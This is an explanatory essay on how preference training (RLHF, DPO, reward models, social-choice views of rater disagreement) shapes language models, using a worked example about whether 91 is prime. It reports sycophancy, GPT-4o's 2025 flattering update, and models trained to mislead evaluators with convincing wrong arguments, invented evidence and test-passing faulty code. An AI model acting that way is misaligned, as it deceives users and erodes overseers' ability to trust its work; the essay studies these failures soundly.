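| Short correction: "No, it isn't." | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Correction with working: "No, 91 = 7 × 13." | 0.20 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Confident agreement: "Yes, it's prime!" | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

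At β = 1 the exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 1.65. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.50, 0.54 and 0.49, and dividing these by their total of 1.54 gives the fourth column. At β = 0.25 the exponentials are 1, 54.6 and 7.4, so the correction with working has most of the probability.

At β = 1, the best model doesn't simply choose the best answer, because the penalty for doing so would exceed the reward. A model that always gave the correction with working would get a reward of 1 but a penalty of ln 5, or 1.61, for a total of −0.61. The unchanged reference model would get a reward of 0.35 and no penalty, for a total of 0.35. The mixture in the table gets a reward of 0.51 and a penalty of 0.08, for a total of 0.43, the highest of the three.

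Mild training (β = 1) raises the probability of the false answer slightly, from 0.30 to 0.32, even though the highest-scoring answer is correct. As β falls, an answer gains probability for as long as its reward is above the model's current average. The false answer scores 0.5, above the reference model's average of 0.35, so it gains at first. Lowering β further pushes the average above 0.5, and the false answer then loses probability. If raters scored this agreement with the user above both correct answers, it would keep gaining, which is one way that rankings can produce sycophancy.

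The solution also shows that training amplifies the majority's preference when β is below 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $e^{r_A - r_B}$ is the raters' odds of preferring A to B. At β = 1, the best model's odds of giving A rather than B are the reference model's odds times the raters' odds. At β = 0.25, they are the reference model's odds times the fourth power of the raters' odds. If 73% of raters prefer A (odds of 2.7 to 1), training multiplies the model's odds of giving A by about 55. For this reason, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that errors that look minor in the reward model can become large in the trained model.

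Unlike next-token training, this objective scores a complete answer, so a token's value comes from the answers that follow from it. Both corrections begin with "No", and most of what follows "No" now scores well, so the probability of starting with "No" rises from 0.70 to 0.84 at β = 0.25. In this ideal solution, any answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero. Researchers dispute whether this kind of reweighting can add ability.

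### Rewards as evidence

Korbak and colleagues noticed that the solution has the form of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence. The reference model is the prior, the term $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ acts as the likelihood, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. On this reading, preference training conditions the reference model on its text being of the kind raters like. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also describes β in these terms, with a large β (a strong penalty) corresponding to a modest update and a small β to treating the evidence as close to absolute truth.

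This view explains why the KL penalty belongs in the objective and isn't just a fix to keep training stable. It also separates two kinds of failure, in which the developers specify the wrong target distribution or training doesn't reach the one they specified. Developers could instead approximate the target posterior without changing any parameters, by sampling answers from the reference model and discarding the unacceptable ones.

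Korbak and colleagues go further, arguing that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for adjusting language models. They point out that maximising reward without the KL term makes models degenerate, while a method that minimises a different divergence, and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, works about as well as the standard one. This is good evidence that much of the standard method's success comes from keeping the model near a target distribution. But the analogy with evidence is loose, because developers choose β and therefore how strong the "evidence" is, whereas in ordinary Bayesian inference the likelihood comes from a model of how the data arose. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little guidance on such choices. It also doesn't explain why, in experiments, the expected reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during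 training.

Real training may not come close to $\pi^*$ either. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance.

### Training on the rankings directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same ideal solution without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula for $\pi^*$ to express the reward in terms of the model it leads to:

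$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

$Z$ is impractical to compute because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it is exactly the sort of constant that rankings can't determine. When we subtract one reward from another, it cancels. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

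$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})}\right)$$

This holds for the three answers about 91. At β = 0.25, the probability of the correction with working rose by a factor of 4, while the probability of the short correction fell to about 7% of its original value. The first factor is 54.6 times the second, and 0.25 times the natural logarithm of 54.6 is 1, the original difference in reward. Each training step makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one and gives the most weight to pairs that the current model ranks wrongly.

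The equivalence holds only if the reference model gives every answer some probability, β is above zero, the network is able to represent the optimum, and training reaches it. Both methods also use the Bradley–Terry model to connect choices to rewards, and both need enough comparisons to determine the reward. The loss above doesn't depend directly on answers that nobody compared, so their probabilities depend on how the network generalises. Rafailov and colleagues left open how this compares with the way an explicit reward model generalises.

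If the data for a prompt contain only responses A and B, and every rater prefers A, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards grows, so no finite reward minimises it. If DPO fully minimised this loss, it would reduce the probability of B to zero, whatever the value of β, and the penalty would no longer keep the model close to its starting point.

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues trained models to write positive film reviews and compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for this stage. DPO achieved higher reward at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO had access to the true reward. If both methods had reached the optimum, they would have tied, so at least one fell well short of it. The team tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models.

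### When raters disagree

The Bradley–Terry model rests on the strong assumption that disagreement between raters is noise around a single shared reward. Korbak and colleagues collected agreement rates from early projects. Pairs of raters agreed 68% of the time in Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries, and 72% of the time for InstructGPT. Some of this disagreement is carelessness, but some must come from people wanting different things.

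The model also puts all answers on a single scale. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, it predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, but real raters may prefer A to C at a different rate. A majority can even prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A when every individual rater is consistent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) notes that a single number per answer cannot represent this cycle.

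Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when the reward model's assumption is false, the model orders answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

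The main step is short. Let $p(a,c)$ be the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $c$. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each answer's reward is zero, which means that

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_c) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

The fitted model must therefore match each answer's *average* win rate, although its predictions for individual pairs may all be wrong. Since the left side increases with $r_a$, answers with higher average win rates get higher rewards.

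Suppose raters compare three answers to a question: a single line, a paragraph and a full page. Of these raters, 55% like brevity and rank the line first, the paragraph second and the page last. The other 45% want detail and rank the paragraph first, the page second and the line last. The line wins 55% of its comparisons with each of the other answers, so its average win rate is 55%. The paragraph wins 45% against the line and 100% against the page, averaging 72.5%. The page averages 22.5%. The paragraph gets the highest reward, although a majority of raters prefer the line to either alternative.

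Solving the equations for this case gives rewards of about 0 for the single line, 0.53 for the paragraph and −0.99 for the page. These rewards lead to the following predictions.

| Comparison | Share of raters | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Single line over paragraph | 55% | 37% |
| Single line over page | 55% | 73% |
| Paragraph over page | 100% | 82% |

The averages are right, but the percentages for all three pairs are wrong, and the first is on the wrong side of 50%. If the reference model gave the three answers equal probability, the best model at β = 0.25 would write the paragraph 89% of the time and the single line 11% of the time.

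The paragraph is a defensible winner because everyone ranks it first or second, whereas 45% of raters rank the single line last. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda's rule tends to favour such compromises, and that its critics think it rewards blandness. A more serious problem is that the paragraph wins only when the page is also an option, even though hardly anyone wants the page. Without the page, the single line beats the paragraph by 55% to 45%.

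The result also depends on how often each answer appears in the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues give a version of the theorem in which pairs need not be sampled uniformly, and each rival counts in proportion to how often it is drawn. In the example, the paragraph wins once the page makes up more than a tenth of the sampled answers. The sampled answers usually come from the model itself, so how often it produces each one helps determine which ranks best. Paraphrases can have a similar effect, because a batch with many versions of one answer gives that answer more weight as a rival. One remedy is to give less weight to clusters of similar answers, but this requires a definition of "similar".

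Raters could also exploit the rule by ranking dishonestly. If the 55% who want a single line put the paragraph last, its average win rate falls to 0.45 and the single line wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point to this incentive as a weakness of preference training, though they don't report anyone acting on it.

### The missing strength of preference

Even unlimited comparisons can't show how strongly each rater prefers one answer to another. Suppose all raters value answer A at 0, while half value answer B at 3 and the other half value it at −1. B is then better by 1 on average. If the two halves instead value B at 1 and −3, B is worse by 1 on average. In both cases exactly half of the raters choose B, so no method that uses only their choices can tell the cases apart.

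Siththaranjan and colleagues show how this loss of information can matter in practice, using a hypothetical chatbot that advises American school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. For a minority, this information may decide whether they can afford to go. Training counts each choice equally, however strong the preference, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less.

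The reward fitted in ordinary preference training ranks answers correctly, by their average value to raters, if raters' departures from that average are random and follow the same distribution for every answer. The ranking can be wrong when some answers divide raters more than others.

### Keeping the disagreement

One response is to give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to do this, so that answers people disagree about get a wide range. Developers can then avoid divisive answers by judging each answer by the low end of its range.

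They tested this on data in which some comparisons reward helpfulness and others harmlessness, so the hidden disagreement is between two sets of instructions. They gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a chatbot to do something harmful. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one in 25% of the pairs. One of the new models did so in 13% when responses were judged by the low end of its range of scores. Judged this way, its accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. When responses were judged by its average score, the figure for jailbreaks was 32%, worse than the ordinary model's, so the gain came from scoring divisive answers cautiously.

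These results concern reward models, and the team didn't use them to train chat models. In the original data, one could usually tell from the prompt which instruction applied, so the team made the conflict sharper by having GPT-3.5 relabel half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion.

### Playing answers against each other

Another response, Nash learning from human feedback, keeps the pairwise preferences and drops the scores. Munos and colleagues introduced the method, which treats training as a game between two models. Each model writes an answer, and a network that predicts raters' choices estimates which answer they would be more likely to prefer. The aim is a model that no opponent can beat more than half the time. In practice, a single model plays against itself, usually with a KL penalty.

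Without the penalty, the solution to the example is always to give the single line, because a majority prefers it to either alternative. If the majority preferences form a cycle, so that each answer loses to another, the solution is to mix several answers. For example, if three equal groups rank the answers *a, b, c*; *b, c, a*; and *c, a, b*, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time.

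A result by Gölz and colleagues, reported by Halpern and colleagues, gives theoretical support for this approach. It measures how far raters' average satisfaction can fall below the best achievable. Suppose each rater values answers between 0 and 1, and let η measure how sharply their choices respond to differences in value. When η is large, the Borda winner can fall short by a factor of at least about η in the worst case. For the game's solution, the worst factor is about η/2, and no method that gets one comparison from each rater can guarantee better. Even this guarantee is weak, because the comparisons still don't record how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. Under some conditions, asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one can reveal what share of raters is of each kind.

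Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, 2026) object that the game still averages over people. An answer that half the population loves and half hates can have the same average win rate as one everyone finds acceptable. The single line is close to such a case. Horwitz and colleagues replace the average with a measure that gives bad outcomes more weight, and report better safety results with no significant loss in overall win rate.

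### Choosing the voting rule

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, offers criteria for judging these methods. Perhaps the least demanding is unanimity: if every rater prefers A to B, A should get the higher reward. Borda's rule satisfies it, but a real reward model may not. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of an answer, minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of many similar losses, can give B the higher reward even though every rater prefers A. This can happen because the same weights have to fit every comparison, and the weights that fit best overall may get one pair wrong.

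*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the proof uses six carefully placed candidates, including two almost identical ones that everyone ranks in the same order. The proof shows that the failure is possible, but not that it is common. Developers often train the features as well as the weights, though Halpern and colleagues cite later work that extends the result beyond weighted sums.

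Developers can also change the voting rule by changing the loss. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) constructs losses whose ideal solutions correspond to different classical rules. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining rankings meets all of a short list of reasonable-sounding conditions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) observes that preference training applies a particular rule, most often Borda's, even when its designers meant to stay neutral.

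Data cleaning can also change the rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model, and treat the minority's choices as noise. The reward model then ranks answers by how many of these votes they win. With the same raters and the same three answers, the winner changes from the paragraph to the single line. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that developers handle such decisions in very different ways in their published training pipelines, and often give only partial reasons or none.

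## How does reward from rankings change the answers?

Preference training mostly changes how often a model gives answers it could already give, but raters can strongly prefer the results. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three sizes, each starting from a GPT-3 model of the same size. Contractors then compared the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data wasn't used in training. They preferred answers from the InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples that helped it follow instructions.

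The rankings account for only part of InstructGPT's improvement, because it was also trained on example answers. Contractors preferred a model fine-tuned on the examples alone to GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt, and training on the rankings improved the results further. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, so the model had not simply learned the tastes of its own raters.

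The smallest InstructGPT has less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters and almost certainly knows less. Its advantage was that it did what the prompt asked, which made some answers more accurate. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than the GPT-3 of the same size, although the larger versions improved. Ouyang and colleagues also found that InstructGPT could miss a false premise in an instruction, and "I think 91 is prime, right?" contains one.

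### When does training make agreement more common?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the ideal solution to the preference objective, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by the total, $Z$. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ agrees with the user's false claim and 0 if it doesn't. The trained model's rate of agreement is then the reference model's average of $g\,e^{r/\beta}$, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the original rate gives

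$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{1}{Z}\,\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\!\left(g(y),\, e^{r(y)/\beta}\right)$$

(The paper's β is the inverse of the one used here.) So agreement becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with $e^{r/\beta}$ among the reference model's answers. The proof doesn't depend on what $g$ marks, so the same condition applies to other properties, such as being long or rude.

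For a behaviour that an answer either has or lacks, the formula reduces to

$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\,\big(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

where $p$ is the reference model's rate of agreement, and each $m$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers of that kind. For the three replies about 91, it gives the following.

| β | Average weight of agreement | Average weight of the corrections | Share of answers that agree |
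|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.49 | 0.32 |
| 0.55 | 2.48 | 2.47 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 7.39 | 16.31 | 0.16 |

When β is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, so only the average rewards matter. Agreement has a reward of 0.5, while the two corrections average 0.29 because the reference model usually writes the curt one, which scores 0. Agreement therefore gains at first. As β falls, the exponential gives more and more weight to the highest reward, that of the correction with working. Agreement peaks at about 32% when β is near 1.1.

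Raters prefer "Yes, it's prime!" over the curt correction 62% of the time, and prefer the correction with working over "Yes, it's prime!" 62% of the time. If the reference model wrote the two corrections equally often, these preferences would cancel out and mild training wouldn't change how often the model agrees. But the reference model writes the curt correction more often, by five to two, so training can push the model towards agreeing even though raters like the explained correction best.

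The change also depends on the factor $p(1-p)$, which would be about a twentieth as large if the reference model agreed only 1% of the time. Mild training therefore has little effect on how often a model agrees when it is confident about the facts.

The same thing happens without any training under best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. With two draws, agreement's share in the example rises to 39%, because agreement gets a higher reward than a curt correction and the correction with working often isn't among the draws. With eight draws, the share falls to 16%.

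Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added either a user's tentative guess or the challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and the rate was similar across three open reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. As the theory predicts, increasing N in best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest. A model trained by reinforcement learning also agreed more often than the model it started from.

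I would put more weight on the direction of these results than on the 30–40%.

 

The researchers produced the two kinds of answer by giving the model different instructions, so the reward models may have been responding partly to an encouraging tone. Some prompts also had no factually correct answer, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The theory assumes unlimited comparisons and training that reaches the optimum, though the result for best-of-N is exact.

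Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is

$$\lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \beta \ln \frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right)$$

In the example, the penalty is 0.10 at β = 1, which lowers the reward for agreement from 0.5 to 0.4 and keeps agreement at 30% of answers. Of all the models that agree no more than the reference model does, the resulting model is closest to the one that ordinary training would have produced. They didn't test the penalty, though they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. To use it, developers need a reliable way to detect agreement and to know which of the users' claims are false. Even then, the model in the example would call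 91 prime 30% of the time.

### Do raters reward agreement?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's published rankings for helpfulness. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from those features. The statistical model was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Whether an answer matched the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured more truthful answers.

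They then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. So it is realistic to rank the three replies about 91 with the explained correction first, agreement second and the curt correction last. The test was deliberately severe, since each agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts and the raters couldn't look anything up.

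Optimising for this reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-N sampling made some kinds of sycophancy rarer. Other kinds, such as praising an argument more when the user said they liked it, increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so rankings can't be its only source.

A better judge would reduce sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions, and kept the one a judge rated highest. With Claude 2's reward model as the judge, about 75% of the kept answers were sycophantic. With an ideal judge that always prefers the truth, about 25% were, presumably because none of the 4,096 answers to those misconceptions corrected the user.

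But agreeing with a user is often right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates rankings where the user's claim was sound from those where it wasn't. Over all claims in Anthropic's rankings, the chosen answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a set of rankings from five countries. This gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

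For false moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also ranks the answers, because people who hold a misconception tend to choose answers that share it. The large gap on Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on these rankings, so they measured the incentive but not its effect on models.

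Replacing the raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the incentive. The same team asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is wrong. Small models trained to satisfy such instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite value. This shows that the mechanism exists, but not that it is common, because the team had picked the 20 values that seemed likely to produce the effect. With 20 random values, the difference went in both directions.

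### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a deployed product began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

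OpenAI put much of the blame on a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company wrote that its changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). Users who give a thumbs-up judge one answer by itself instead of ranking several, but their ratings enter training in the same way as rankings. If users give more thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, adding this signal raises the average reward for agreement, and the covariance result predicts that the model will agree with users more often.

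According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter account, some testers had said that the model seemed slightly "off", but it did well when real users compared it with the old version, and OpenAI released it. The preference data had therefore measured what users liked in the short term, as intended. The explanation is OpenAI's own diagnosis, not the result of a controlled experiment.

### When the score rises and the quality falls

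In the examples so far, the reward model has represented the raters correctly. Real reward models make mistakes, and hard optimisation favours the replies they overrate. Suppose the reference model has a fourth reply to the question about 91, a page of impressive-sounding nonsense, which it writes once in a thousand times. Raters would hate it, but the reward model was trained on nothing like it and gives it a reward of 3. The best model writes this reply about 1% of the time at β = 1 and 92% of the time at β = 0.25.

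Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect, called over-optimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of the raters, fitted smaller reward models to its choices, and then optimised against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. For best-of-N sampling, the large model's score followed the curve

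$$R = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d = a/2b$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Larger reward models put off the decline.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) attributes the decline to a change in the data. Developers fit the reward model to rankings of the starting model's answers, but training then changes the answers. A reward model that can't represent the raters' preferences exactly will make errors where its training data contains few comparisons. Even unlimited rankings of the starting model's answers may therefore not lead to the best final model.

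Ackermann and colleagues' remedy is to refit the reward model periodically, giving more weight to comparisons between answers that the current model is likely to write. Each comparison's weight is the product of the factors by which its two answers' probabilities have changed. At β = 0.25, the correction with working has become 4 times as probable and agreement 0.54 times as probable, so a comparison between them gets a weight of about 2.2. A comparison between agreement and the curt correction, which the model now seldom writes, gets a weight of 0.04. The method requires no new rankings, and Ackermann and colleagues report that it produces better summaries and chatbot answers than standard reinforcement learning and DPO. But it can't add information about the page of nonsense if no rater ever saw such a page.

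### Seeming right and being right

Fresh rankings can correct a reward model that mispredicts the raters' preferences, but they don't help when the raters are mistaken. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes such mistakes more common. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Human evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

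Only one of the three set-ups used preference rankings, taken from Chatbot Arena. Another used a reward model fitted to people's judgements of whether an argument's answer was correct. The third automatically rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which roughly imitates how people check code.

| Task and reward | Change in evaluators' approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted as right |
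|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena rankings | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of correctness | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In all three cases, the models' correctness barely improved. The evaluators' error rate was 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become careless.

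The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and cited more convincing evidence, some of it invented. Before training, a model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which revealed the error. The trained models' faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the few tests that evaluators wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program failed the evaluator's tests, though it passed 58.3% of the full set.

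Training may only have strengthened habits that win approval, so "mislead" needn't imply any intention. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The models were small, with 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators had little time and were often wrong from the start. Training would reward misleading answers less often if raters could check them easily.

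Training here made the arguments more coherent, but the answers stayed about as likely to be wrong. A coherent argument from the model is therefore weaker evidence of reasoning than it usually is from a person.

### Length, confidence and variety

Raters often assume that a longer answer is more thorough. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) found that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement that preference training brought over training on example answers. That improvement was in measured preference, so the result is as much evidence about the judges as about the models. Some extra length is useful, as in the correction of 91, where the longer version is better because it includes an explanation.

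Preference training can also make a model overconfident. Suppose a calibrated model gives its most likely answer to some questions a probability of 70%, and raters choose that answer 62% of the time, whether or not it is true, because it sounds more familiar. At β = 0.25, training raises the answer's probability to about 95%, but the answer is still right on only 70% of the questions. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) shows that the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice exam questions grew from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points after preference training.

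A taste for familiar text also narrows the range of answers. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found that raters favour typical text even between answers of similar quality. They model this as a bonus of $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ in the reward, where α measures the strength of the taste. Putting the bonus into the ideal solution gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

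With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the exponent is 3. If the reference model tells three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the trained model tells them 78%, 17% and 5% of the time. The trained model keeps much of the variety, and a different prompt can bring it out. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with a probability for each, instead of a single answer, the diversity of creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Their tests included models from 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

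### Sycophancy in the models of 2025 and 2026

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages written to invite undue agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. An AI grader judged the answers and matched human verdicts on about 92% of a sample. Because the messages were designed to be difficult, these rates don't show how often the models are sycophantic in ordinary use. But the wide range suggests that developers can nearly eliminate this kind of agreement and that some haven't done so.

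Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message also raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 7 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, and the user's own profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding profiles when a task calls for factual correction.

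These tests show how finished models behave, but not how much of that behaviour comes from rankings. Measuring that would require comparing each model with the version from just before preference training, as Shapira and colleagues did with a small open model. The companies behind the leading chat models generally don't release those versions.

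## Which stage of training produces the gains in reasoning?

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after preference training by giving both versions the same multiple-choice exam questions. The base model averaged 73.7% and the finished one 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability on exams came mainly from next-token training.

GPT-4's base model could also work through math problems. With a few worked examples in the prompt, it solved 92.0% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, while GPT-3.5 solved 57.1%. The model had seen similar problems, because OpenAI had included part of GSM8K's training set in GPT-4's training text. But it reached this score before any rater had ranked its answers.

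The finished GPT-4 did poorly on harder mathematics. It scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, an American school competition, which is below the 37.5 given for leaving every question blank. The exam comparison therefore provides little evidence about what later training can do for difficult problems. It also excludes questions that need a written answer, where following instructions helps.

Other developers found larger effects. *How RLHF works, part 2*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter *Interconnects*, quotes two of them. In its announcement of Llama 3, Meta credited preference rankings with greatly improving the model's reasoning and coding. On a hard question, Llama 3 would sometimes produce a correct line of reasoning among several wrong ones, and it learned from the rankings to favour the correct one. The developers of Qwen, a family of Chinese models, found that DPO made people like the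 answers more but lowered benchmark scores.

These findings are compatible, because preference training favours whatever distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones. It can favour correct solutions over faulty ones or friendly answers over curt ones, depending on the pairs. When a question has a known answer, developers can automatically pair correct solutions with faulty ones, and preference training on those pairs comes close to training on verifiable rewards.

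### Does later training only select a style?

The GPT-4 result fits a broader idea, which *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities from next-token training, and later training teaches it which familiar formats to use when responding to users.

If so, a few examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues made a model called LIMA by fine-tuning a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no rankings and no reinforcement learning. People compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts, and judged LIMA's equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

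This shows that rankings aren't necessary for a pleasant and useful assistant. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because the test prompts asked for things like travel plans and parenting advice, and the evaluation measured preference. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, show how much preference and correctness can differ. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, and tested both on new GSM8K problems.

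| Training examples | Problems solved | GPT-4o preferred its answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from LIMA | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| 1,000 worked solutions | 46.5% | 0.24% |

The judge, GPT-4o, nearly always preferred the model that was usually wrong, since it wrote like a chatbot.

Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the team added thousands more. The models were trained on example answers, so the experiment doesn't show that rankings have the same effect. The training and test problems also came from the same collection, and the researchers acknowledge that the models may have learned to apply reasoning they already had. Even so, a model that needs thousands of examples to apply an ability well is learning more than a format.

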